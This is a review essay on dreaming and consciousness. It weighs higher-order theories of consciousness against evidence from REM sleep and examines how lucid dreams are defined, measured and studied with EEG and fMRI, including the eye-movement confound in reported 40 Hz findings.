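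This is a fair objection to the idea of a special dream area, but it does not affect the simpler possibility that one area outside the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex produces higher-order representations in both waking and dreaming. Weisberg mentions several candidates, listed in *Consciousness Inside and Out*. Peter Carruthers connects consciousness with the system people use to understand minds, which may be in medial prefrontal cortex. Antonio Damasio connects it with a form of self-consciousness that Weisberg places in the anterior cingulate cortex. Hans Flohr proposed groups of neurons distributed across the brain and linked by a particular type of synapse.

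The scans that count against the dorsolateral area favour two of these. According to *Dreaming as a story-telling instinct*, midline frontal areas become active again in REM sleep, at levels that equal and sometimes exceed those of waking, while the areas at the sides remain as quiet as in NREM sleep. If higher-order representations are in the midline areas, vivid dreams in REM sleep are not puzzling. But this activity does not show that the representations are there, since the same areas take part in emotion and much else.

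Carruthers's theory avoids the argument for two further reasons. First, it does not tie experience to the access that underlies report, so it does not include premise 1. Second, in the version Sebastián discusses, a sensory state is conscious because it is available to the mind-reading system, which would recognise it as a representation. This availability makes an experience of red represent both red and something seeming red. The system need not be representing the state at the time, so low activity is weaker evidence against a theory of this type. A system that is doing little may still be able to respond, and REM sleep would be a problem only if it left the system unable to respond at all.

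| Theory | What makes a sensory state conscious | Suggested location | Bearing of low dorsolateral activity in REM sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | A thought that one is in that state | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, as a working hypothesis | Counts against the location, and against the theory only if no other location is possible |
| Lau | A decision that the sensory signal is real | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | May help to explain why people dream |
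| Carruthers | Availability to the system for understanding minds | Medial prefrontal cortex | None |
| Damasio | A link between sensory activity and the brain's representation of the body | Anterior cingulate cortex | None |

Sebastián agrees that his argument does not affect theories like Carruthers's. He says he aimed only to undermine the idea that experience requires cognitive access, and he doubts that Damasio's proposal needs higher-order representations.

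Brain injuries have raised the same question about location. *Higher-order Thought v. Higher-order Cortex* summarises a talk in which Benjamin Kozuch argued that if higher-order theories are true, prefrontal damage should cause obvious losses of consciousness, which it does not. Liad Mudrik replied that the prefrontal cortex's association with higher mental abilities does not mean that higher-order representations must be there. Higher-order theorists do not appear to have published another direct reply to Sebastián since 2014, but Fleming took much the same position as Mudrik in 2025.

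The reply protects the theory but makes it harder to test. Rosenthal had at least named a brain region where evidence could count against his theory, and Sebastián rightly counts that as a strength. A theorist who no longer places higher-order representations in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex should say where they are and what brain activity there should look like in sleep with and without a dream.

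### Is access missing in dreams?

Sebastián wants a case of experience without the access that underlies report. He infers from the low activity of one brain area that dreamers lack this access, but there are more direct ways to check. Someone who dreams of being chased may decide to hide, choose a cupboard and worry about being found. If the dream happened as reported, its contents were available to the dreamer for reasoning and for controlling the dream body. Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder act on such contents with their real bodies, and lucid dreamers can signal during REM sleep whether they see anything.

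Sebastián himself distinguishes experiences whose content a person cannot report from experiences that happen in circumstances that prevent reporting, and he puts dreams in the second group. Someone who is awake but paralysed and unable to speak still has access to what they see. If dreamers have access to their dreams while the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is largely inactive, the natural conclusion is that access does not depend on that area. Premise 2 would then be false, though premise 1 could still be true.

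Dreamers seldom stop to ask whether what is happening makes sense. Domhoff (2023) proposes a hierarchy in which ordinary dreaming involves knowing facts but not reflecting on oneself, and the front-most brain networks contribute only in rare moments of self-awareness. The low prefrontal activity of REM sleep fits this proposal well. But Rosenthal's theory does not require that kind of reflection, because a dreamer can have a thought like "I am seeing a dog" without stopping to consider it.

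Peter Fazekas and Georgina Nemeth asked in 2018 if dream research could settle whether perceptual experience requires access, and they reached a similar conclusion. They distinguished a direct argument from an indirect one. The direct argument is based on the low dorsolateral activity in REM sleep. The indirect argument starts with the location of the brain activity that accompanies dreams. If this activity is confined to the posterior hot zone, and access depends on the front of the brain, then experience does not require access.

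Fazekas and Nemeth reject both arguments because both depend on an assumption about where in the brain access happens. They argue that cognitive access is not a single process and that scientists do not understand its neural basis well. At least one relevant form of access seems to work without the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and perhaps without any frontal activity. Even if only the back of the cortex were active in dreams, experience might still require access.

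This criticism is convincing, but it creates a problem for defenders of access. If access can happen anywhere, the claim that experience requires it no longer predicts anything about the brain. They need to say which form of access they mean. Making content available to the next step of a dream is much less demanding than holding it in working memory for a later report, and the two could easily depend on different brain areas.

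Fazekas and Nemeth think white dreams are the most promising evidence. If the sleeper had a detailed experience but never had access to its details, then experience does not require access. Faint or forgotten dreams would not show this, because a faint dream has few details to access, and the sleeper may have had full access to a forgotten dream while dreaming it.

Researchers could make some progress by training a program to recognise faces or places from brain activity during dreams that people can later describe, and then applying it to white dreams. If the program detected faces as clearly in white dreams, those dreams would probably not be faint, which would leave forgetting and lack of access as explanations. To tell these apart, researchers would need evidence of whether the content affected other things during sleep, such as the person's eye movements or their answers to a question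 asked during the dream.

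## Knowing that one is dreaming and being conscious

Lucid dreamers have provided some of the best evidence that people have experiences in REM sleep. Some researchers also hope that comparing lucid dreams with ordinary ones will help explain consciousness. Whether this comparison can help depends on what lucid dreamers know and whether people need that knowledge to have experiences.

### What counts as a lucid dream

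In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that they are dreaming. The Dutch psychiatrist Frederik van Eeden coined the term in 1913. Skeptical Inquirer (1991) calls the term something of a misnomer, because "lucid" here does not mean clear or vivid. Someone can have a vivid dream of flying over a city and never suspect that they are dreaming.

Van Eeden also described lucid dreamers as remembering their waking lives and able to act freely. According to *To Dream, Perchance to Draw* (Zadra and Green, 2025), some researchers still call a dream lucid only if the dreamer can reason and remember much as they do when awake, and others require some control over the dream. Defining lucidity only as knowing that one is dreaming is more useful, because researchers can then investigate whether these abilities accompany lucidity instead of assuming that they do.

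A dreamer can be lucid without controlling the dream. Dave Green, an artist and experienced lucid dreamer, spent two years asking characters in his lucid dreams to draw something for him. At a dream bus stop, one man complained about having to do this again but drew some tents and a car in a jungle. The other people at the stop then crowded round Green and followed him when he tried to leave, and he began to fight them off. Although Green knew he was dreaming, he could rarely predict what the characters would do next.

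A dreamer who says "this is a dream" and still flees from a monster may be lucid too. Fear does not always go away when people know they are safe; some hesitate to step onto a glass floor even though they know it will hold. The dreamer may also have stopped thinking about what they know. *Measuring consciousness in dreams* (Voss, Schermelleh-Engel and colleagues, 2013) mentions "lucid lapses", in which people know that they are dreaming but still take another character to be real. But a dreamer may say the words without being lucid, just as part of the dream's story. Someone who dreams of acting in a play, and whose line is "this is a dream", is not lucid unless they also judge that the theatre and the audience are a dream. Someone who dreams of waking up and telling their family about a lucid dream is not lucid either.

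Many lucid dreamers fail to draw the right conclusions from knowing that they are dreaming, so a test based on those conclusions would miss them. In a 1992 paper in the journal *Dreaming*, Deirdre Barrett examined the lucid dreams of 50 people. She checked whether the dreamers understood that the other people were dream characters, that their actions would have no physical effects after they woke, and that they could ignore the laws of physics. She also checked whether they remembered their waking lives correctly. Only about half of the longer accounts met any one of these conditions, and fewer than a quarter met all four. In *Exploring the range of reported dream lucidity*, Mallett, Carr and colleagues (2021) retell the dream of someone who realised he had left his wallet in a dream house. He made the keys appear in his hand to unlock the door, although he needed neither the keys nor the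 wallet.

### "I am seeing red" and "I am dreaming"

On Rosenthal's theory, a dreamer consciously sees a red door only if they also have the thought that they are seeing red. The idea is appealing because, as *Higher-order theories of consciousness* explains, we do not call a perception or feeling conscious if the person having it is wholly unaware of it. Closer To Truth's *Rosenthal's Higher-Order Thought* points out that this higher-order thought need not itself be conscious. It usually isn't, because people would need a further thought about it to notice it. If the theory is right, every dream that people experience involves many of these unnoticed thoughts.

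"I am dreaming" is a judgement about a person's whole condition. Most dreamers never make it, and lucid dreamers normally notice that they are making it. Ordinary dreamers who take themselves to be awake are wrong about that, but they can still be right that they are having an experience of red.

On Rosenthal's theory, someone who becomes lucid gains a conscious thought, "I am dreaming", and an unnoticed thought that makes it conscious. But if they were already experiencing a red door before they became lucid, they must already have had the thought "I am seeing red".

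### What the comparison can test

People have experiences in both lucid and ordinary dreams, so comparing the two is best suited to testing theories of metacognition, the ability to monitor and judge one's own mental states. For example, if people become lucid by noticing that something impossible has happened, lucid dreams should tend to be stranger than ordinary ones. Voss and colleagues found no reliable difference in how realistic people judged the two kinds of dream to be, but Mallett and colleagues found that people rated their more lucid dreams as more bizarre. Mallett's participants had practised questioning whether they were awake, which may have made strange events more likely to trigger lucidity. Lucid dreamers can also make a dream stranger by deciding to fly, so researchers need to know whether the strange events came before lucidity.

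To test a theory of what makes a state an experience by comparing lucid and ordinary dreams, researchers need a further assumption, such as that one brain system produces both the thought "I am seeing red" and the thought "I am dreaming". If that system were inactive in dreams until people became lucid, then people would have experiences without higher-order thoughts in ordinary dreams, and Rosenthal's theory would be false. Without such an assumption, greater activity in some part of the brain during lucid dreams would not favour any theory, because every theory allows that an additional thought requires additional brain activity.

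One might also assume that more self-monitoring produces richer experience, in which case lucid dreams should be more vivid. Mallett's participants gave somewhat higher vividness ratings to their more lucid dreams, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Even a clear relationship would not show that lucidity makes dreams more vivid, because people may find it easier to become lucid, or to remember having been lucid, when a dream is vivid.

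### Primary and higher-order consciousness

Hobson and Voss describe ordinary dreaming as mainly primary consciousness, which consists of perception and emotion tied to the present. Secondary, or higher-order, consciousness adds reflection on oneself, abstract thought and planning. On their view, lucid dreaming is a hybrid in which part of the brain works in the primary way and part in the secondary way. Higher-order consciousness here means a group of abilities that people can lose while still having experiences, which is different from a higher-order thought in Rosenthal's sense.

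In *Volitional components of consciousness vary across wakefulness, dreaming and lucid dreaming*, Dresler, Eibl and colleagues (2014) see this as the main scientific value of lucid dreams. Both lucid and ordinary dreams can occur in REM sleep without a change in the brain's overall level of activity, so comparing the two should isolate higher-order consciousness.

However, Voss and colleagues recognise that the distinction does not fit dreams neatly. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman introduced it to separate animals that live in a "remembered present" from those, like humans, that can use language to think about the past and future. Ordinary dreamers are usually absorbed in the present scene, which suggests primary consciousness, but they also hold conversations and think in words. Ordinary dreams therefore usually count as primary consciousness if the term means being unable to think beyond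 the present scene, but not if it means having no language.

### Does lucidity restore access?

Another proposal uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and cognitive access. It holds that people have phenomenal consciousness when awake and when dreaming, but that access is reduced, though not absent, in ordinary dreams and stronger in lucid ones. This is meant to explain why people accept absurd events in dreams, forget most dreams and can report from lucid ones. The proposal also holds that experience occurs when many brain areas exchange signals, before a global workspace makes the content available. Workspace theorists would reject that claim.

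The account needs to specify what dreamers lack access to. A dreamer hiding from a pursuer has access to the events of the dream, but usually not to the facts that they went to bed an hour ago and that the pursuer cannot hurt them. Becoming lucid may therefore restore access to facts about waking life without changing access to the dream itself. If so, comparing lucid and ordinary dreams would not show whether experience requires access to its own content.

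Lucid dreamers also lack full access to their stored knowledge. Zadra and Green describe a study by the psychologist Paul Tholey in which a lucid dreamer asked a dream character for a word the dreamer did not know. The character replied "Orlog", and the dreamer later found in a dictionary that this was a Dutch word for "quarrel". If this was more than a coincidence, the dreamer's brain had stored a word that the dreamer could not knowingly recall. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how little lucid dreamers may know about where their dreams come from.

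### Do ordinary dreamers reflect on themselves?

*The Relationship Between Dreaming and Autonoetic Consciousness* (Domhoff, 2023) argues that ordinary dreams lack autonoetic consciousness, a self-reflective awareness that the psychologist Endel Tulving linked to memory for events in one's own life. Domhoff thinks dreaming resembles daydreaming, but people can notice that they are daydreaming. Domhoff argues that this view is compatible with Joseph LeDoux's broader theory of consciousness, but does not claim to show that either is correct.

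There is good evidence that people reflect in ordinary dreams. *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* (Mutz and Javadi, 2017) cites reports of REM dreams in which people puzzle over impossible events, consider alternatives before deciding and think about what other characters are thinking. Voss and colleagues cite a review by Tracey Kahan, who found that people in non-lucid dreams also think about their own behaviour, intentions and emotions. In "pre-lucid" dreams, people even wonder whether they are dreaming and conclude that they are not.

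Domhoff could reply that this is not autonoetic, because a dreamer can think about what to do next without recalling their own past. That distinction is reasonable, but it would let him claim only that ordinary dreamers lack a connection with their life history, not that they lack self-reflection in general.

Kahan and others argue that waking and dreaming differ only in how much people reflect, since people also spend much of their waking time not reflecting. Dresler and colleagues reply that a daydreamer who stops to consider their situation will almost never mistake the daydream for reality, whereas an ordinary dreamer may consider whether they are dreaming and still get it wrong. This is a real difference, but it does not show that dreamers reason badly. Voss and colleagues point out that if everything in a dream could have happened in waking life, it may be rational for the dreamer to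 believe they are awake.

### Measuring lucidity

Voss and colleagues developed the Lucidity and Consciousness in Dreams scale (LuCiD) to measure how lucid and ordinary dreams differ. People rate 28 statements about a recent dream from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers used factor analysis, which identifies statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, to sort them into eight groups:

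- **Insight:** knowing that the events, characters or dream body are not real.
- **Control:** changing the dream in ways impossible in waking life.
- **Thought:** thinking about one's actions, experiences or other characters.
- **Realism:** having events, thoughts and emotions like those of waking life.
- **Memory:** remembering waking life, intentions and plans.
- **Dissociation:** seeing oneself from outside or being someone else.
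- **Positive emotion** and **negative emotion** form the other two groups.

The team developed the scale with 158 dream reports and tested it on another 151, 117 of them from people just woken from REM sleep. Lucid dreams differed most from ordinary dreams in insight, scoring almost three points higher. This is partly true by definition, because the participants had already said which of their dreams were lucid. Lucid dreams also scored 1.6 points higher on control. The two kinds of dream did not differ reliably in realism or negative emotion.

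The results for thought are less clear. Voss and colleagues write that people thought more in lucid dreams, but their table of results shows the opposite. *Virtual reality as a metacognitive training tool for lucid dreaming* (2026) supports their written conclusion, since lucid dreams in that study scored higher than ordinary ones on thought, as well as insight, control, memory and positive emotion.

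Voss and colleagues also infer that people do not necessarily become lucid by reasoning, because thought and insight were only moderately correlated (0.47). The scale is poorly suited to testing this, because its statements about thought concern how often dreamers thought about things, and a single good inference would be enough to make someone lucid.

According to *Dreams and Dissociation*, Voss and Hobson define lucid dreams by insight, control and dissociation. Mallett and colleagues object that even lucid dreams scored below the midpoint on control and dissociation. If people usually disagree that a lucid dream had some feature, that feature should not be part of the definition.

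Mallett and colleagues had thirteen students practise techniques for becoming lucid and rate, each morning for a week, how aware they had been that they were dreaming. The students rated about half of the dreams they recalled above "not at all". But one student who chose "just a little" explained, "I had no idea I was asleep", and others had only noticed something odd. Clear statements that the student had realised it was a dream began to appear at "pretty much", the second-highest rating. The measured success of the training ranged from 5% to 69%, depending on the lowest rating the researchers counted as lucid and whether they counted nights or people. Studies that use different cutoffs may therefore be comparing quite different mental states.

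### How much volition returns in lucid dreams?

Dresler and colleagues tested whether lucid dreamers regain the sense of acting freely that they have when awake. Ten people who had about two lucid dreams a week filled in a questionnaire after an ordinary dream, after a lucid dream and at the end of a day. They rated statements about their volition, or ability to form and carry out intentions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). The table gives the average scores.

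| Aspect of volition | Waking | Lucid dreams | Ordinary dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting freely according to one's will | 3.10 | 3.33 | 2.21 |
| Planning in an organised way | 2.81 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Acting promptly on intentions | 2.43 | 3.43 | 2.49 |
| Concentrating without distraction | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Access to one's feelings and intentions under stress | 3.35 | 3.23 | 3.03 |
| Freedom from contradictory feelings and behaviour | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
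| Overall | 2.93 | 2.85 | 2.47 |

Lucid dreamers felt as free as they did when awake and acted on their intentions more promptly, but they planned hardly more than in ordinary dreams. Dresler and colleagues suggest that lucid dreamers seldom need to plan because they know the obstacles are not real. That may be right, but the scores still count against the team's description of lucid dreaming as "full-blown consciousness including all higher-order aspects". They also count against treating ordinary dreamers as passive, since people acted on their intentions about as promptly in ordinary dreams as in waking life.

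With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed differences in the other three aspects. The participants also rated what each state was generally like, using the latest dream or day as a reminder, so their answers may partly reflect what experienced lucid dreamers believe about lucid dreaming.

### Rating dreams against waking life

People who rate dreams and waking life separately may use a scale differently each time. Temel Başer, Uzer and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging dream and wake states*, developed a questionnaire in which every answer compares a dream with waking life. People rate 35 aspects of the dream on a scale where 3 means "the same as when awake", lower scores mean less and higher scores mean more. The aspects fall into eight groups, including metacognitive awareness, memory, emotion, and the sense of time and space. The researchers developed the questionnaire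 with 432 people and checked its structure with another 211.

The results give some support for distinguishing lucidity from ordinary reflection. Metacognitive awareness correlated at 0.35 with a measure of self-awareness within the dream, but only at 0.19 with a measure called "lucid mindfulness". Both correlations are modest, but people who monitor their thoughts in a dream are evidently not always aware that they are dreaming.

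The questionnaire also uses 0 both for an absent experience and for a question people cannot answer, and the researchers include these zeros in the averages. Someone who had two experiences at full waking strength (rated 3, 3 and 0) therefore has the same average as someone who had three weaker ones (rated 2, 2 and 2). Researchers who want to know whether an ability is weakened or missing in dreams should therefore report the zeros separately.

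Nearly all the data came from people at home, so nobody knows which dreams came from REM sleep. In a small laboratory trial, the team woke four people from REM sleep 13 times. Their average score was 2.53, somewhat below the waking score, but their emotion score of 2.97 was almost equal to the waking one. The team has not yet compared lucid with ordinary dreams. If the same people completed the questionnaire after both kinds, with eye signals to confirm the lucid ones, researchers could see which abilities change when people realise they are dreaming and which are already present in ordinary dreams.

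## What brain recordings of lucid dreams have shown

Something in the brain must change when a dreamer realises that they are dreaming. Many researchers expect the change to be in prefrontal cortex, because parts of it are less active in REM sleep and more active when people reflect on themselves while awake. The idea is hard to test, because few people have lucid dreams often and even fewer have them in a laboratory.

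Early EEG studies linked lucid dreams to different changes in brain activity. *Awake or Sleeping?*, a 2023 review, lists studies that found stronger alpha waves, stronger beta waves (13 to 20 Hz) over the parietal lobe, stronger activity near 40 Hz over the frontal lobe, and weaker delta waves over frontal and central areas. The 40 Hz result became by far the best known.

### Voss's hybrid state

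In *Lucid dreaming*, Voss, Holzmann and colleagues (2009) trained six students to become lucid by autosuggestion before sleep and to signal with their eyes, then recorded each student with 19 electrodes on up to five nights. Slow activity in lucid dreams was like that of ordinary REM sleep, but fast activity was stronger. The difference was greatest near 40 Hz, and activity at that frequency was strongest over frontal areas and the sides of the frontal lobes. Coherence, which measures how closely the signals at two electrodes vary together, was about as high in lucid dreams as in waking and clearly higher than in REM sleep. The team, which included Allan Hobson, concluded that lucid dreaming is a hybrid of waking and dreaming.

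LaBerge (2010) points out that the comparison used only three people, each with a single lucid dream. The dreamers made repeated eye signals during the lucid stretches but not the ordinary ones, so any difference could reflect the signalling. The ordinary stretches also came from earlier in each REM period.

### How eye movements can look like brain activity

LaBerge's most important objection concerned the brief electrical spike that the eye muscles produce when they contract to start a quick eye movement. Because the spike is sharp, it contains many frequencies, but most of its power is in the gamma band, the fast range that includes 40 Hz. The spike is strongest near the eyes, where the frontal electrodes are.

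Suppose, using invented numbers, that the brain contributes 10 units of 40 Hz power at a frontal electrode in both lucid and non-lucid dreams, and that each eye movement per second adds 4 units. If there is one eye movement every two seconds in non-lucid dreams and three in lucid dreams, the electrode records 12 units in non-lucid dreams and 16 in lucid ones. Lucid dreams would then seem to have a third more frontal activity, even though the brain's contribution was the same. The electrical spike from an eye movement also reaches several electrodes at once, which can raise the coherence between them.

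Voss and colleagues had corrected their recordings for eye movements. But the usual correction, which subtracts a share of the signal recorded beside the eyes from each scalp signal, tends to leave the muscle spikes behind. LaBerge suggested removing every stretch with a visible eye movement. That would be safer, but it would miss eye movements too small to notice in an ordinary recording.

Benjamin Baird, Giulio Tononi and LaBerge tested the objection in 2022 with 14 signal-verified lucid dreams from six people. The BIAL Foundation's *Are lucid dreams a mixture of sleep and wakefulness?* gives their results. The sleepers moved their eyes more often in lucid dreams than in the rest of the same REM periods. After the researchers removed the spikes, the data were more than five times as likely if frontal 40 Hz power was the same in both states as if it differed. A second cleaning method, which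 splits the recording into separate sources and discards those that come from the eyes, raised this to about 100 times.

Lucid dreams still had slightly less low-frequency and beta power and slightly higher signal complexity, but all of these were within the normal range for REM sleep. REM sleep alternates between stretches with bursts of eye movements and quieter stretches, and Baird's team concluded that lucid dreams occur when REM sleep is unusually active. This agrees with a 1986 finding by LaBerge and colleagues that, in the 76 lucid dreams they studied, activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and breathing, was already higher in the 30 seconds before the dream became lucid.

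Data from six people cannot rule out a special role for frontal cortex in lucid dreams. But the 2009 result is no longer good evidence for one, because eye movements explain the signal and the original sample was tiny.

### One dreamer in a brain scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, so electrical spikes from the eye muscles do not contaminate it. In 2012 Martin Dresler and colleagues recorded EEG and fMRI together and compared lucid with ordinary REM sleep. According to *Neural effects of lucid dreaming workshops* (2025), they found more activity during lucid REM sleep in the prefrontal cortex, the parietal lobes and the areas where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. *The Phenomenology of Offline Perception* reports that the prefrontal areas included the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain.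 The precuneus was also more active.

This scan is still the best evidence that prefrontal cortex becomes more active in lucid dreams, but it is a case study of one dreamer. Lucid dreamers in a scanner also have to remember their instructions, keep the dream going and decide when to signal, all of which could involve prefrontal cortex. *Minds and Brains, Sleep and Psychiatry* presents the scan as support for Voss's EEG finding. Both results point to frontal activity, but if the EEG signal came from the eyes, only the scan is evidence for it.

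### The brains of frequent lucid dreamers

It is easier to scan people while they are awake and ask how often they have lucid dreams. *Lucid Dreaming Frequency Associated With Grey–White Matter Networks* (De Pisapia, Taskiran and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies that did this. In 2015, Elisa Filevich and colleagues found more grey matter in the frontopolar cortex of people who often had lucid dreams. In 2018, Baird and colleagues found no structural difference in the regions they examined, but at rest their frequent lucid dreamers had stronger connections between the left frontopolar area and areas around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes.

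De Pisapia's team scanned 30 people, some recruited from online groups for lucid dreamers. A program divided the scans into 13 patterns of grey matter and 13 matching patterns of white matter. The researchers looked for links between these patterns and how often people said they had lucid dreams or recalled any dream. One matched pair and one other grey-matter pattern were linked to lucid dreaming, and two other white-matter patterns were linked to dream recall. The patterns linked to lucid dreaming included frontal, temporal and parietal areas, the precuneus and the cerebellum.

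De Pisapia and colleagues tested 26 patterns against two kinds of dreaming, giving 52 possible links. If none were real, two or three would still be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Five passed, but two of those were a matched pair and so not independent. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test their models on new people. The result justifies a larger study but does not yet establish anything about lucid dreamers.

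Even a reliable difference would not show what happens during a lucid dream, because people who often notice that they are dreaming may also be more reflective when awake, and years of practice could change the brain. In De Pisapia's sample, people who had more lucid dreams also recalled more dreams in general, with a correlation of 0.65. Any link with lucidity may also depend on the prefrontal area studied. In a study by Neider and colleagues, which *Dream characteristics in a Brazilian sample* describes, people who did well on a task that depends on ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower, inner part) reported more lucidity in their dreams, but people who did well on a dorsolateral task did not.

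### Can electrical stimulation make a dream lucid?

If frontal activity near 40 Hz causes lucidity, producing that activity should make dreams lucid. In 2014 Voss's group tested this on 27 people with little experience of lucid dreaming. During REM sleep, the researchers passed a weak alternating current through the participants' foreheads at various frequencies, or applied no current, and then woke them to rate their dreams on the LuCiD scale. Ratings of insight into the dream were higher after stimulation at 25 or 40 Hz.

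Critics replied that the ratings were still close to the bottom of the scale. Voss's group had counted a dream as lucid if its ratings were well above average, but people can give such ratings without ever having thought "this is a dream" while dreaming. When Mallett and colleagues asked people what they had meant by low ratings of lucidity, some said they had only noticed something odd. The sleepers in the 2014 experiment also made no eye signals to confirm that they were lucid. In addition, a current applied to the forehead can stimulate the eyes, which might change a dream without involving frontal cortex. The experiment provides some evidence that stimulation changes how people describe their dreams, but very little evidence that it makes the dreams lucid.

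Voss's group continued to defend the frontal account. *Insight and Dissociation in Lucid Dreaming and Psychosis* adds that spontaneous lucid dreams are most common in childhood and puberty, when the frontal lobes are completing their connections with the rest of the brain. This coincidence is weak evidence for the account, because so much else changes at that age.

### Pooling recordings from five laboratories

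Baird, Mota-Rolim and Dresler concluded in a 2019 review that the field needed larger samples and better methods. Demirel, Gott and colleagues (2024) made the largest attempt to provide them in *Electrophysiological correlates of lucid dreaming*, which the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in April 2025. They combined recordings from two laboratories in Germany and one each in the Netherlands, Brazil and the United States. After discarding 16 recordings for reasons such as unclear eye signals, they had 44 from 26 people, one of whom supplied 13. Five of the 44 recordings used only six electrodes, 20 used 29, and 19 used 64 or 128.

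The team cleaned every recording in three steps:

1. A standard program removed interference from the power supply and identified faulty electrodes.
2. A second program learned from the 20 quietest minutes of each recording what that person's clean signal looked like. It then worked through the rest two seconds at a time and rebuilt whatever departed too far from this.
3. A third used the electrodes beside the eyes and over the heart to work out how signals from those sources spread across the scalp, and removed these patterns.

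To check the result, the researchers located individual eye-muscle spikes and measured the power around them before and after cleaning. The power fell with all three types of equipment, but some of the signal remained on the right side of the head in the 128-electrode recordings. Demirel and colleagues also accept that cleaning can remove real brain activity.

The researchers compared each lucid dream with three stretches of the same length from the same session: relaxed waking with closed eyes, REM sleep from earlier in the session, and REM sleep from closer to the lucid dream. The two REM comparisons are useful because, as Mutz and Javadi note, lucid dreams usually come late in the night. If a lucid dream differs from the earlier REM sleep but not from the later REM sleep, the difference may have more to do with the time of night than with lucidity.

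At the six electrodes that all 44 recordings shared, lucid dreams did not differ from ordinary REM sleep in the power of any frequency band, and the 40 Hz difference was again absent. Lucid dreams differed clearly from waking, with much less alpha power and less fast activity. Both this study and Baird's used recordings from Stanford, and LaBerge took part in both, so the two studies are not fully independent. But Demirel's study had a much larger sample and used a different method to clean the recordings.

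The researchers did a finer analysis of the 19 recordings with the most electrodes. They mapped activity at 59 positions on the scalp and used two methods to estimate which parts of the cortex it came from. They also measured connectivity by how consistently the waves in one area lead or lag those in another. This measure gives little weight to signals that reach two places at exactly the same moment, as a spike from the eyes does. The table gives the results of the 2024 version.

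| Difference in lucid dreams | Against earlier REM sleep | Against later REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Less theta power at the scalp | Yes, left of centre | Yes, from the centre to the back |
| Less delta power at the scalp | Yes | No |
| Less beta power (12–30 Hz) in the estimated sources | No | Yes, with both methods |
| More power at 30–36 Hz in left-hemisphere sources | No | With one method |
| More alpha connectivity | Yes, with both methods | With one method and one of two measures |
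| More connectivity at 30–36 Hz | With one method | No |

Demirel and colleagues emphasise the lower beta power, which they locate in right central and parietal areas, including the temporo-parietal junction. The junction combines information from the senses into a sense of one's own body, and stimulating it in awake people can make them feel that they have left their body. Some theorists link beta waves to maintaining the current state of mind, so the team suggests that a drop in beta power could accompany a reassessment of whether the scene is real. They also suggest that greater alpha connectivity reflects more self-awareness.

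Both interpretations came after the results. A lasting sign of lucidity should appear in comparisons with both earlier and later REM sleep, and neither difference passed this test. Beta power was lower only in the comparison with later REM sleep, while the connectivity result was much stronger in the comparison with earlier REM sleep. Only the drop in theta power appeared in both, but in partly different places, and it was too small or too local to show up in the six-electrode analysis. The team had no scans of the participants' own brains and estimated the sources using a standard brain, which makes the locations less certain. Demirel told PsyPost for *Lucid dreaming sparks complex brain connectivity rarely seen in sleep* that the work was "almost entirely exploratory".

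Another weakness of the comparison, which the team acknowledges, is that nobody collected dream reports from the ordinary REM sleep. Some of that sleep may have been dreamless, and lucid dreams may also be more vivid or have different content. Any of these could produce a difference that has nothing to do with knowing that one is dreaming.

### The moment of the first signal

Becoming lucid may be too brief an event to show up in an average over a whole dream. Demirel and colleagues therefore examined the 15 seconds on either side of the first eye signal, using the first five seconds of that period as a baseline. Power at 30 to 36 Hz was higher than baseline from two seconds before the signal until seven seconds after it. The estimated sources included the right precuneus, which is active when people think about themselves and also stood out in Dresler's scan.

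Power at 36 to 45 Hz rose too, mostly in left prefrontal and frontopolar cortex. The team thinks the eye signal itself probably caused this rise, and is right to be suspicious. But eye-muscle spikes also add power below 36 Hz, so the rise in the precuneus may come from the eyes too, though its distance from them makes this less likely. Even if the precuneus rise is real, it may not reflect lucidity, because the dreamers were also remembering an instruction and making a deliberate movement at that moment. Some of them may also have been lucid for several seconds before they signalled, so the period used for comparison may have included lucid dreaming.

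### Studies since the pooled analysis

Herrero, Corfdir and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory study of non-ordinary states of consciousness during sleep*, recorded three lucid dreams, one in each of three people. None differed reliably from the same person's REM sleep at any frequency, and all three differed from waking. The lack of a reliable difference from REM sleep would be weak evidence alone, since the researchers seem to have had about six short segments from each state. But equally little data was enough to show that two episodes of sleep paralysis differed from both REM sleep and waking, with less theta and more fast activity than REM sleep. By this measure, sleep paralysis looks more like a mixture of two states than lucid dreaming does.

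Another recent experiment, *How sleeping minds decide* (2026), had people signal lucidity during naps by frowning and then smiling. If the signal and the later report agreed, the researchers counted all the REM sleep in that nap as lucid. This gives them more data, but people can become lucid partway through a dream and then lose lucidity, so some of the sleep counted as lucid was probably ordinary. That would make any difference between lucid and ordinary REM sleep look smaller.

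### Is lucid dreaming a mixture of sleep and waking?

Hobson and colleagues base the hybrid view on the assumptions that waking and dreaming are two states of consciousness, that they are normally separate, and that they coexist in lucid dreams. LaBerge objects that this reasoning assumes reflection belongs to waking. He compares it to arguing that since most mammals do not fly, bats must be a cross between birds and rats. He thinks lucid dreams simply show that people in REM sleep can reflect.

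This dispute is partly about what "hybrid" means. Everyone can agree that lucid dreamers combine a dream with abilities that are more common in waking, but the recordings mostly count against the claim that their brains are physiologically halfway between REM sleep and waking. In Demirel's 2024 results, the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the EEG averaged about 0.114 in ordinary REM sleep, 0.117 in lucid dreams and 0.126 in waking. That puts lucid dreams about a quarter of the way from REM sleep to waking, and the difference from REM sleep was not statistically reliable. According to PsyPost's account of the published version, complexity was higher in lucid dreams than in REM sleep, as Baird's team had also found. The difference may well be real, but complexity varies by about as much within non-lucid REM sleep.

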